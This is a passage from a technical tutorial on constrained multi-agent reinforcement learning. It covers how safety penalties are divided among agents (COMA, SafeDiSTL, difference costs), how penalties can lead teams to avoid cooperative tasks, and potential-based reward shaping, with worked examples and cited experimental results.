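The choice of default action can determine which agents are penalised. Suppose all three robots push forwards and the load hits the obstacle. If the default is to rest, every robot has a difference cost of zero, because the other two would have caused the collision anyway. If C's default is to push sideways, its difference cost is 1. In the lifting task, if A lifts alone and the default is to wait, A's difference cost is 1 and B's is 0, although B could also have kept the load level by lifting.

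Difference costs also take more computation, because the algorithm has to simulate a separate alternative for each agent or learn a model that predicts the cost of actions the agents did not take. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest penalising each agent by the amount it increases the team's risk, but they describe finding a general method as an open problem.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA avoids choosing a default by comparing an agent's action with the average over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to take them. For a cost critic $Q_C$ that takes the joint action as input, the cost advantage of agent $i$ is

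$$A^i_C(s,\mathbf a)=Q_C(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid h_i)\,Q_C\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},a')\big).$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which holds the teammates' actions fixed and varies only the agent's own. When C pushes the load into the obstacle, its baseline is 0.5 and its cost advantage is $1-0.5=0.5$. A's baseline is 1, because the load would have hit the obstacle whatever A did, so A's cost advantage is 0 and it gets no blame for pushing.

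A centralised critic makes this possible because it can estimate the value of joint actions that the team did not take, without extra simulation. Foerster and colleagues designed the critic to keep the calculation small. It takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. For ten robots with five actions each, that is 5 outputs instead of nearly ten million. A value function like MAPPO's scores only states, so it cannot supply these comparisons. A designer who wants them for the safety cost needs a critic that also takes actions as input.

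Subtracting the baseline reduces noise. It does not bias the gradient because, as Amato explains, the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. The table shows the effect for the lifting robots when they lift with probability one half and the penalty weight is 1. It lists how strongly each outcome moves A towards lifting, which is A's score if it lifted and minus its score if it waited.

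| Outcome | Same score for both robots | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 8 | 5.5 |
| Only A lifts | −3 | −0.5 |
| Only B lifts | 3 | 5.5 |
| Both wait | 2 | −0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The averages are equal, but the variance falls from 15.25 to 9. With COMA, A's policy moves towards lifting when B lifts and slightly away from it when B waits, whichever action A took.

If A lifts alone, the formula gives both robots a cost advantage of 0.5, because either could have prevented the tip by acting differently. B also has a reward advantage of $-5$, because lifting would have earned the team 10. The combined scores are therefore $-0.5$ for A and $-5.5$ for B, so most of the correction goes to B, which waited.

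These comparisons are only as accurate as the critic's estimates for actions the team rarely tries. If C has almost never pushed sideways, the critic may not have learned that pushing sideways avoids the obstacle. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft combat, where it outperformed other actor-critic methods on average, but the task had no separate safety cost.

### Large populations of interchangeable agents

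Comparing every agent with its alternatives takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of agents. *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studies problems, such as ship traffic in a busy strait, where the agents' effects on one another depend only on how many agents of each type there are.

Suppose a channel can safely hold 20 ships and 25 enter. If the cost is the number of ships above the limit, the team's cost is 5. Removing any one of the 25 would lower it to 4, so each ship that entered has a difference cost of 1 and each ship that stayed out has none. The ships are interchangeable, so one calculation covers all 25.

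For this to work, the cost has to fall with each small improvement. If it were simply 1 whenever the channel was over its limit, removing one ship would leave 24, still over the limit, so the cost would stay at 1 and no ship would get any blame. The same problem arose with the three robots that all pushed forwards.

An earlier paper, *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards*, developed difference rewards for such populations when the system's reward does not split into individual parts. Ling and colleagues extended credit assignment to constraints. They found that the standard method of adding a multiplier to the reward performed poorly because it did not identify which agents contributed most to a violation. Their alternative draws on fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the others' average past behaviour. Ling's later thesis, *Reinforcement learning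 for sequential decision making with constraints* (2023), describes the method as a combination of fictitious play and Lagrangian relaxation that assigns credit for both the task and the constraints.

Ling and colleagues tested the method on maritime traffic management and on routing in a vehicle network. It kept violations low and needed much less training data than the best previous methods. It does not suit the jointly pushed load, where a robot's position matters and swapping two robots could change the outcome.

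### SafeDiSTL step by step

Zheng and colleagues developed SafeDiSTL for such cases. It measures how strongly each agent's action influenced the violation and divides the penalty in proportion. Before training, the designer writes the requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "the load always stays clear of the obstacles".

1. The team completes an episode, and the algorithm computes its robustness, which is the smallest safety margin at any step:
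$$\rho=\min_t\min_j g_j(s_{t+1}).$$
Each $g_j$ is one margin, such as the distance from the load to an obstacle minus the required clearance. If $\rho$ is negative, the team broke the requirement, and the episode's cost is $-\rho$. Otherwise the cost is zero.
2. The algorithm spreads this cost over time with a running maximum, so each step has an increment $\Delta c_t$ equal to the amount by which it worsened the worst violation so far.
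3. It replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:
$$\tilde\rho=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{t,j}\exp\big(-\beta g_j(s_{t+1})\big).$$
4. It differentiates $-\tilde\rho$ through the simulator's equations of motion to find the sensitivity to each agent's action at each step:
$$z_{i,t}=\left\|\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}}\right\|.$$
5. It normalises the sensitivities at each step into weights that add up to 1:
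$$w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_k z_{k,t}}.$$
If all the sensitivities are practically zero, every agent gets the same weight.
6. It charges each of the $N$ agents
$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}.$$
7. It trains a cost critic on each agent's own charges and a centralised cost critic on the undivided increments.
8. It updates each actor with the combined advantage $A_R-\lambda A^i_C$, where $A_R$ is the team's reward advantage and $A^i_C$ comes from that agent's charges. The update uses PPO's clipped objective.
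9. It updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the average undivided cost of the episodes.

Suppose the cost rises by 0.6 at some step and the three agents have sensitivities of 4, 1 and 1. The weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the charges are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Step 6 includes the factor $N$ so that the mean charge equals the original increment of 0.6, because the algorithm averages over agents when it updates the policy. Equal division would charge every agent 0.6.

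The smoothing in step 3 spreads the sensitivity over several time steps. An exact minimum depends only on the worst margin, so its derivative with respect to every other margin is zero. With margins of $-0.5$ and $-0.4$ at two time steps and $\beta=10$, the smooth version gives them 73% and 27% of the weight. The algorithm uses the smooth score only to compute the weights and always calculates the cost from the exact score.

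The derivative in step 4 covers the whole episode, so it includes delayed effects. A push may bring the load closest to the obstacle only some time steps later, and the derivative accounts for the load's motion until then. A robot that is not touching the load has almost no influence on it, so it receives almost none of the penalty.

In step 7, each agent's critic takes that agent's observation and the running maximum as input, and its predictions provide the cost advantage for the actor. The centralised cost critic takes the full state as input and affects the actors only indirectly, through an extra training term that pulls the average prediction of the agents' critics towards its own.

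The multiplier follows the undivided cost because the budget limits the team's total, and dividing the blame does not change that total. With a budget of 0.5, a team with a cost of 0.6 is over its limit. Judged by a charge of 0.3, it would appear to be within the limit and the multiplier would fall. Judged by a charge of 1.2, it would appear far over the limit and the multiplier would rise too quickly. One version of the update divides the excess by the budget:

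$$\lambda\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda+\eta\,\frac{\hat C-d}{d},\,0,\,\lambda_{\max}\Big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the average episode cost. This makes the step size independent of the units of cost, but it requires a budget above zero.

### Experiments on transport, navigation and traffic

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with unconstrained MAPPO and with two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. They trained every method with six random seeds and, within each task, for the same number of simulation steps.

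In the transport task, three robots pushed a square package around one, two or three circular obstacles. An episode counted as safe only if the package kept its required clearance throughout. In the navigation task, four agents moved through two staggered passages to a shared destination while keeping their radio network connected. The table shows percentages of test episodes, averaged over the seeds.

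| Task | Measure | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | Reached the goal | 75.7 | 0 | 33.9 | 42.2 |
| | No violation | 10.4 | 9.1 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| | Both | 8.8 | 0 | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| Transport, two obstacles | Both | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Transport, three obstacles | Both | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | Reached the goal | 51.2 | 11.9 | 53.0 | 71.9 |
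| | No violation | 0.9 | 31.3 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| | Both | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 43.9 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was five times MAPPO-Lagrangian's, and the gap was much larger than the variation between seeds. With three obstacles, neither method solved the task. SafeDiSTL's rate was 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian's 2.2% is weak evidence of an advantage.

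In navigation, SafeDiSTL was slightly less likely than MAPPO-Lagrangian to keep the network connected, but it reached the goal much more often. Zheng and colleagues suggest that staying together in the passages also helped the agents avoid obstacles that would have slowed them down.

In the traffic task, each agent controlled how quickly vehicles left its region for the core. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three constrained methods almost eliminated the time the core spent above its limit.

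### How much the division itself contributed

Besides dividing the cost differently among agents, SafeDiSTL used a running-maximum cost and one policy network for all agents, whereas the constrained methods MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian used per-step costs and a separate network for each agent. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the division better in a set of ablations that kept the shared network but divided the cost equally. They tried both kinds of cost, and updated the multiplier either in fixed steps or with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size.

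| Measure | SafeDiSTL | Equal, running maximum | Equal, running maximum, Adam | Equal, per-step | Equal, per-step, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success, one obstacle | 35.6% | 0.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe success, two obstacles | 16.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe success, three obstacles | 3.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe success, navigation | 43.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
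| Traffic trips, relative to MAPPO | 71.4% | 78.6% | 100.2% | 38.8% | 88.1% |
| Time above core limit, relative to MAPPO | 0.3% | 0.5% | 100% | under 0.1% | 98.5% |

The second column is the closest comparison. With one obstacle, the equally penalised team was nearly as safe as SafeDiSTL's but hardly ever reached the goal. Dividing the blame mostly restored the team's ability to do the task, which fits the deadlock Zheng and colleagues describe. With three obstacles, the equally penalised team had no violation in 62.2% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for SafeDiSTL's team, but never reached the goal.

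In traffic, equal division did better than SafeDiSTL, completing more trips while keeping the core below its limit almost as consistently. This may be because all six regions feed the same core in much the same way, so an equal share is close to each agent's true contribution. The two Adam versions completed even more trips, but they did so by doing little to keep the core below its limit.

### What influence leaves out

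SafeDiSTL needs derivatives through the dynamics, which can be hard to obtain when objects collide. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and running the simulator again. In the transport task, three robots each choose two force components at each of 500 steps, so testing every component would take 3,000 extra runs per episode. But only the steps where the cost rises need weights, so an episode with 20 such steps would take only 120 extra runs.

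The sensitivities measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. If A pushes the load towards an obstacle and C pushes it away with equal influence, they receive equal penalties, even though C made the collision milder. C can still learn over many episodes that pushing away leads to smaller penalties, but this way of dividing the penalty does not help it learn that.

The penalty can also fall on the wrong agent when a harmful action comes well before the cost it causes. The weights for a cost increment come from the actions at the step where the cost rises. Suppose one robot steers the load towards a collision, and ten steps later another robot has the most influence just before impact. The second robot then receives most of the penalty. Its critic can propagate that penalty back to its own earlier actions, but not to the first robot's.

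The gradient can still be biased when the total cost is preserved, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can reduce its charge by becoming less influential, even if the team's cost stays the same. In the worked example, if the first agent's sensitivity fell from 4 to 1, all three charges would be 0.6. The first agent's charge would halve while the team's cost remained 0.6, so training could reinforce letting go of the load. COMA's baseline does not create this incentive, because it leaves the expected gradient of the team's cost unchanged.

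The weights also depend on how the designer represents actions. If one robot's force commands are in units ten times as large as its teammates', its sensitivity is ten times as high for the same physical influence. The designer therefore has to put all the agents' actions on a comparable scale before dividing the cost.

Even an accurate measure of influence may not identify which agent should change its behaviour. The robot with the most influence on a collision may also be the robot whose detour would delay the job most. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) treats how to divide a shared penalty as something to learn during training, and selects shares that improve the agents' overall welfare. The choice of shares matters most when agents have separate rewards, because changing the shares then also changes which agents give up reward to keep the group safe.

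## How penalties can teach a team to avoid the task

Safety penalties fall mostly on agents that attempt the task. In a lifting task, for example, robots can tip the load only if they try to lift it. A team that is still learning fails often, so a penalty can make attempting the task score worse than doing nothing. The agents may then stop attempting the task before they have learned to do it safely.

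### When lifting stops paying

In the lifting task, the team earns 10 if both robots lift and loses $\lambda$ if only one does. Suppose each robot lifts with probability $p$. If A lifts, B joins it with probability $p$, so the expected score is $10p-\lambda(1-p)$. If A waits, B still tips the load with probability $p$ and both robots share the penalty, so the expected score is $-\lambda p$. A's gain from lifting is the difference:

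$$10p-\lambda(1-p)+\lambda p=10p-\lambda(1-2p).$$

This formula and the figures that follow from it are hand calculations for the example, not experimental results. At $p=0.2$, the gain is $2-0.6\lambda$, which is negative once $\lambda$ passes 3.33. Learning then makes each robot less likely to lift, even though lifting together is still the best policy at every penalty weight.

The decline speeds up. Suppose each robot has a lift preference $\theta$, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and training follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1. With a penalty weight of 5, the probability of lifting falls from 0.2 to 0.176 after one update and to 0.147 after two. The loss from lifting grows from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.1, because each robot's teammate lifts less often.

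The table gives the penalty weight above which training makes the robots less likely to lift, first when both robots share the penalty and then when only the robot that lifts alone receives it. This threshold depends heavily on how often the robots already lift.

| Probability of lifting | Shared penalty | Only the lone lifter pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
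| 0.4 | 20 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | none | 10 |
| 0.6 | none | 15 |

No shared penalty can discourage lifting once the robots lift at least half the time. If B will probably lift, A is more likely to tip the load by waiting than by lifting, so a larger penalty gives A a stronger reason to lift.

Penalising only the robot that lifted discourages lifting at a smaller $\lambda$, although it seems fairer. A now receives no penalty for waiting, so its gain from lifting is $10p-\lambda(1-p)$ and the threshold for $\lambda$ at $p=0.2$ falls to 2.5. A difference cost with waiting as the default action avoids this problem. It also penalises only the lone lifter for a tip, but when both robots lift it gives A a cost of $-1$, because B would have tipped the load if A had waited. This credit restores the gain to $10p-\lambda(1-2p)$, so penalties for causing failures need to be combined with credit for preventing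 them.

The threshold also falls if the team is larger or if robots can do something useful instead of lifting. If three robots all had to lift together and the team was penalised whenever only one or two lifted, the threshold at $p=0.2$ would be 0.67. With four robots, it would be 0.16. If each waiting robot in a team of two added 1 to the team's reward by doing a small job, the threshold would fall from 3.33 to 1.67.

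### Relative overgeneralisation

The robots' avoidance of lifting is an example of relative overgeneralisation, which also occurred in the Climb Game described earlier. An action that is excellent when the partner chooses the matching action, and bad otherwise, can have a lower average reward than a mediocre action that works whatever the partner does.

A team can learn to avoid a cooperative task even without an explicit penalty. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, a game whose rewards are all zero or positive. An agent that chooses the cooperative action gets 4 if its partner does the same and 0 otherwise. The cautious action gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 2 if it does not. Against a partner that chooses at random, cooperating averages 2 and caution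 averages 2.5, so the first updates favour caution. The partner then has even less reason to cooperate. If a task's rewards already favour caution in this way, a safety penalty widens the gap between the two averages.

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, derived the shared-penalty threshold for a different kind of learner. They analysed value decomposition networks (VDN), which estimate the team's value as a sum of one value per agent and let each agent pick its own highest-valued action. In their example, two agents stand next to a prey and can move left, move right or try to catch it. Catching it together earns $r$, and a lone attempt incurs a penalty, written here as $\lambda$. If future rewards are zero, the catch action looks worse than moving when

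$$r<\lambda\left(\frac1p-2\right),$$

where $p$ is the teammate's probability of trying to catch. With $r=10$, this is the same condition as for the lifting robots. Agents that choose among the three actions at random turn away from catching if the penalty exceeds the reward. If the teammate tries to catch three times in seven, the penalty has to be three times the reward.

Possible future rewards make the problem worse. In this example, attempting a catch ends the episode whether or not it succeeds, while moving lets the agents try again later. An attempt is therefore the better choice only if its expected reward exceeds what the agents could expect to earn by continuing.

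As in the Climb Game, an accurate centralised critic does not prevent this. Suppose $p=0.2$, $\lambda=5$ and the critic correctly assigns 10 to lifting together, $-5$ to a lone lift and 0 to waiting together. A does not control B, so A's update averages these values over B's behaviour. Lifting averages $0.2\times10-0.8\times5=-2$ and waiting averages $-1$, so the update makes A less likely to lift. This is correct while B's policy stays the same, but it does not account for the possibility that B could learn to lift too.

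The critic in this example evaluates the team's current policies, but a critic trained to estimate the best achievable values may not help either. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018) tested MADDPG in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*. They describe its critic as learning optimal values from stored experience, but its actor updates still take teammates' actions from that store, which is another way of averaging over poor partners. In their test, two agents each chose a number, and the reward had a broad peak of 0 and a narrow peak of 10. The gradient pointed towards the lower peak almost everywhere. MADDPG never found the higher peak in 50 runs, while a method that searched widely over joint actions before settling found it in 72% of runs.

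### A threshold in the penalty game

The penalty game is a standard test with an adjustable penalty, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The team earns 10 if one agent picks the first action and the other picks the third. If both pick the first or both pick the third, it receives a penalty $k$, which is zero or negative. If both pick the second, it earns 2, and every other combination earns 0. With a random partner, the first action averages $(k+10)/3$ and the second averages $2/3$, so the second action, which never risks the penalty, looks better once $k$ is below $-8$.

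*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) tested nine algorithms, including MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO, on 25 rounds of this game. With no penalty, all nine scored 250 or very close to it, or 10 per round. With a penalty of 25, 50, 75 or 100, all nine scored about 50, or 2 per round. These were each algorithm's best results during training, averaged over five runs. Raising the penalty from 25 to 100 made no difference, presumably because 25 was already well past the threshold.

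Other results on the game conflict. Christianos and colleagues report that MAPPO and a simpler centralised-critic method, MAA2C, reached the reward of 10 even with a penalty of 100. *Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024) reports that the methods it compared with its own settled on locally optimal policies. One possible reason is that the benchmark's agents shared one network, whereas those of Christianos and colleagues had separate networks that could start with different action probabilities. Sharing cannot fully explain the conflict, because the benchmark's agents did learn to choose different actions when there was no penalty. The random-partner calculation predicts the direction in which learning starts, but chance differences between agents may still lead to a different outcome.

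### Too few successes to learn from

Once the robots rarely lift, removing the penalty may not get them to resume lifting. At $p=0.01$, lone lifts occur on about 2% of steps, well within a budget of 0.1, so the multiplier falls and eventually reaches zero. Lifting is then once again worth more than waiting, but a joint lift happens only once in 10,000 steps, compared with once in 25 at $p=0.2$.

The learning signal shrinks accordingly. With no penalty, the expected gradient on a robot's lift preference is

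$$p(1-p)\times10p.$$

This is 0.32 at $p=0.2$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.01$. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, robots that start at $p=0.2$ pass $p=0.5$ in three updates. Robots that start at $p=0.01$ need about 520 updates just to get back to $p=0.2$.

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes recovery less reliable. At $p=0.01$, a batch of 4,096 steps, the size that Aydeniz and colleagues used, would contain on average about 81 lone lifts but only 0.4 joint lifts. About two-thirds of batches would contain no joint lift. The critic would train on roughly 200 failures for every success, compared with eight at $p=0.2$.

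The multiplier's delay adds to the damage. If it starts at 5 and changes with a step size of 0.05, it needs about 1,000 updates to reach zero, even though the team is within its budget throughout. Over that time, the remaining penalty would reduce the probability of lifting from 0.01 to roughly 0.0004, and a joint lift would then happen about once in seven million steps.

Costs become rare as well. If a careful team violates its constraint once in 1,000 steps, a batch of 4,096 contains about four violations. If violations occur independently, that number has a standard deviation of about two, so an estimate of the team's cost from a single batch can easily be off by half. A multiplier that follows each batch closely will therefore respond partly to chance. The cost critic also has very few violations from which to learn which actions are dangerous. This matters most for algorithms such as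 PPO, which discard older data. If the team starts attempting the task again, its cost critic may have seen almost no recent examples of how attempts go wrong.

### The predator-prey experiments

Three experiments from 2020 and 2021 varied the penalty for uncoordinated attempts in larger teams. All three used a grid where eight predators had to catch prey together, and subtracted a penalty from the team's reward when too few of them tried. They test how a fixed penalty affects learning, without a separate safety cost or budget.

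*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) used eight prey, each of which two adjacent predators could catch. Each predator saw only the five-by-five area around it. Gupta and colleagues made the task harder, with three prey that each needed at least three predators to attempt the capture at once. Both experiments mainly compared methods that, like VDN, learn a value for each agent's own action and combine these into one value for the team. QMIX combines them more flexibly than VDN, but still requires the team's value to rise whenever any agent's value rises. Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent that attempting a catch is good with a partner and bad without one.

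In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train actor-critics on a version of the two-predator task. They used two ordinary designs as comparisons, both with a critic that received all the agents' observations. In one, each actor received only its own observations, as in most centralised-critic teams. In the other, the actors, like the critic, received all the agents' observations, even at run time.

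| Experiment | Learners | Reward per catch | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmer and colleagues, two predators per catch | Value factoring | 10 | 0 | VDN matched the best method |
| | | | 1.5 | VDN failed completely |
| | | | 2 | VDN, QMIX and independent learners had a return of 0 |
| Li and colleagues, two predators per catch | Actor-critic | 10 | 0 | Both ordinary designs learned, but slowly |
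| | | | Above 0 | Own observations: slow learning, then a suboptimal result. All observations: no positive return |
| Gupta and colleagues, three predators per catch | Value factoring | 1 | 0 | VDN and QMIX solved the task |
| | | | 0.004 | VDN still solved it |
| | | | 0.008 to 0.016 | VDN and QMIX failed |

The penalties that stopped learning were only 15% of the reward in the first experiment and less than 1% in the third. The hand calculation for the lifting robots suggests that such small penalties can be enough because each additional agent required makes success by chance much rarer, while failed attempts remain common. Gupta and colleagues caution that their two-agent formula does not apply exactly to the full task, which has more actions and does not end after a failed attempt.

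Successes also become rare under their exploration settings. Each predator eventually takes random actions 5% of the time, chosen from up to six actions. When all six are available, a predator whose policy avoids capture will therefore attempt a capture about once in 120 steps. Three such predators beside the same prey would all attempt it in the same step about once in 1.7 million steps.

The ordinary actor-critic design reached a suboptimal outcome even with a centralised critic that read every observation, and it did worse when the actors received all the observations too. Li and colleagues attribute the worse result to the large joint observation space and the inefficiency of simply joining the observations together. The actors also still chose their actions separately, so each remained uncertain whether a partner would join in. In a typical failure on this task, all the predators crowd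 into a corner and stop exploring.

Each paper's own method did much better by representing pairs of actions, sharing information through a learned graph, or training on related tasks. The penalised tasks were therefore solvable, and the other methods failed because of how they learned.

Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in StarCraft combat, where the standard reward does not penalise a team for losing its own units. They added a penalty for when the team's units were damaged or killed. When this penalty had half the weight given to enemy losses, VDN and QMIX won almost every battle on the maps tested. At equal weight, they and several newer methods failed on many maps, including some that the benchmark classes as easy. A method's score under the standard reward may therefore be a poor guide to how it will learn when the reward also penalises harm to the team.

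A penalty small enough to let a team learn the task can be too small to teach the team to avoid failed attempts. The same paper trained teams with a penalty of 0.004, then tested them without further training under penalties of 0.2 and 0.5. Teams trained with VDN and two newer value-factoring methods had solved the original task but did badly in these tests, because they had never learned to avoid failed attempts.

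### Tests with safety costs

Recent tests with actual safety costs show similar behaviour, but its causes are harder to isolate. In experiments by Aydeniz and colleagues, for example, agents stood still to avoid collisions.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* trained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on three simulated tasks, two with ants and one with a half-cheetah, under tight cost limits. After one million steps, MACPO met the limits on all three tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on two, but only with very low reward. After ten million, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three limits with far more reward, including 1,549 and 1,723 on the ant tasks, so its early caution was evidently a temporary stage in learning.

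In one set of three runs on an ant controlled by two agents, MACPO's average reward rose from 268 to 798 between one and ten million steps, while its average cost rose from 0.2 to 10.5. The cost was probably low at first because the ant was doing little. Inaction can make a team look safe whether it has not yet learned to act or has learned to avoid the task. After ten million steps, MACPO met only one of the tight cost limits, the one for the half-cheetah.

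Unlike the lifting task, these tasks do not punish one agent for trying without the other, because the agents share a single body. The transport experiments of Zheng and colleagues are closer to the lifting task. With three obstacles, the equally penalised team was mostly safe but never delivered the load. This fits the pattern the lifting example predicts, though deadlock from misplaced blame would also produce it. MACPO failed differently on the same tasks, violating the constraint in more than 90% of episodes.

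### Telling avoidance from safety in the training curves

A team can receive a low safety penalty either because it has learned to do the task safely or because it has stopped trying. For example, two robots that lift a load safely can receive the same penalty as two that never attempt the lift.

| Measure | Each robot lifts 5% of the time | Each robot lifts 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | 0.095 | 0.095 |
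| Task reward per step | 0.025 | 9.025 |
| Share of one robot's lifts that tip the load | 95% | 5% |

The last row is worth plotting throughout training, together with the number of attempts. A team that is learning safety keeps attempting the task and fails in a smaller share of attempts, whereas a team that is learning avoidance almost stops attempting it, and its few remaining attempts fail at least as often as before.

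A curve of the penalised reward can mislead. At $p=0.2$ and $\lambda=5$, the robots average $-1.2$ per step. If they gradually stop lifting, the average rises towards zero, and the curve looks like steady improvement. A penalised return that rises from below zero and then flattens at the value of doing nothing is a strong sign that the team is avoiding the task. In the first predator-prey experiment, that value was 0, and VDN and QMIX ended up there under the largest penalty.

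A team that is learning successfully can get worse results for a long time before it improves. As robots go from lifting 20% of the time to nearly 100%, their cost first rises from 0.32 to 0.5, because lone lifts are most common when each robot lifts half the time. Christianos and colleagues saw something similar when two agents had to push a boulder together and lost 0.1 for pushing alone. Their method had negative returns for the first half of training, which they interpret as the agents continuing to try promising joint actions despite the penalties. It then reached higher returns than any method they compared it with, so a designer who stopped the run early because of its poor returns would have discarded the best one.

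Cost can also rise for a good reason when a team starts within its budget. The method proposed in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* had an average cost of zero on both ants after 100,000 steps. The cost then grew as the policy used the unused budget to earn more reward. On one ant, it exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, then fell back below it. Cost that stays at zero while task reward is flat and a large budget goes unused is more suspicious than cost that settles near the limit.

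When a team has learned to act safely, its task reward holds steady or rises as the penalty multiplier falls. If the reward stays near zero long after the multiplier has reached zero, the penalty is no longer suppressing it, and a likely cause is a lack of successful examples.

Designers should plot each training run separately, because the average of successful and failed runs can look like a team of middling ability that no run produced. Some versions of the method that Böhmer and colleagues tested reached nearly the best possible return in some runs and 0 in others. They suggest that, in the failed runs, the method could not represent the joint actions of the agents that happened to succeed early. The learned policy then stopped trying to catch prey, so no later success could correct it.

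Even the unpenalised return can be misleading if it includes rewards for partial progress. In the transport tasks of Zheng and colleagues, MACPO never reached the goal, but its average return was about 49 with one, two or three obstacles. Plotting completed tasks separately would have made this failure visible.

None of these signs proves that a team has learned to avoid the task too soon. If no policy can do the task within the budget, avoiding it is the right behaviour and produces the same curves. The lifting robots are a clear case only because a perfectly safe way to lift is known.

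## Restoring the learning signal with shaping and exploration bonuses

A team that has stopped attempting its task rarely succeeds even by chance, so lowering the penalty may not get it started again. The designer then has to add another learning signal. They can reward progress towards the task, reward new observations, let the agents practise before the penalty applies, or warn them of danger so that fewer attempts fail. Some of these additions also change which policy is best.

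### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Suppose the two robots start away from the load and must walk to it together before they can lift it. Lifting it ends the episode. A simple way to help them learn is to give them a bonus of 9 every time they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, robots that arrive on the first step and lift on the second earn $9+0.9\times10=18$. Robots that arrive, walk away and come back forever earn 9 on every other step, which adds up to $9/(1-0.81)\approx47$, so the bonus makes pacing back and forth the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar case, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles to collect a reward for progress.

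Potential-based shaping avoids this by charging the robots when they leave. The designer assigns a potential $\Phi$ to each state and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. If the potential is 10 beside the load and 0 elsewhere, arriving still earns $0.9\times10-0=9$, but leaving earns $0.9\times0-10=-10$. The departure comes one step later, so it counts as $-9$ and the round trip totals zero.

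The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an endless episode with a bounded potential,

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every term after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees it without further assumptions about the environment.

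The shaping terms around a single loop do not always add up to zero. A round trip that starts beside the load earns $-10+0.9\times9=-1.9$, and standing there earns $0.9\times10-10=-1$ per step. These negative values do not discourage the robots from being near the load, because the shaping terms from there add up to $-10$ whatever the robots do next.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the discounted potential-based shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term depends on where and when the episode ends, so it can change which policy is best.

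Suppose a lone lift also ends the episode, and the designer leaves the potential at 10 when the episode ends. Robots that arrive on the first step and tip the load on the second keep $0.81\times10=8.1$ of shaping reward. With a penalty weight of 5, the discounted penalty for tipping the load is $0.9\times5=4.5$. Their return is 3.6 higher than that of robots that never approached, so the shaping now rewards an unsafe failure.

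Setting the potential to zero in every final state fixes this. The last shaping term is then minus the potential of the second-to-last state, and the total is again $-\Phi(s_0)$. The same applies at a time limit if the algorithm treats it as a real ending. If the algorithm instead treats the limit as an interruption and adds the critic's estimate of later reward, the designer should keep the potential, because a critic trained on shaped rewards already subtracts it from that estimate.

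### What the guarantee means for a team

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. In the lifting task, always lifting and never lifting are both equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. With the teammates' policies fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever policy it chooses, so a policy change that did not increase the return before shaping still does not.

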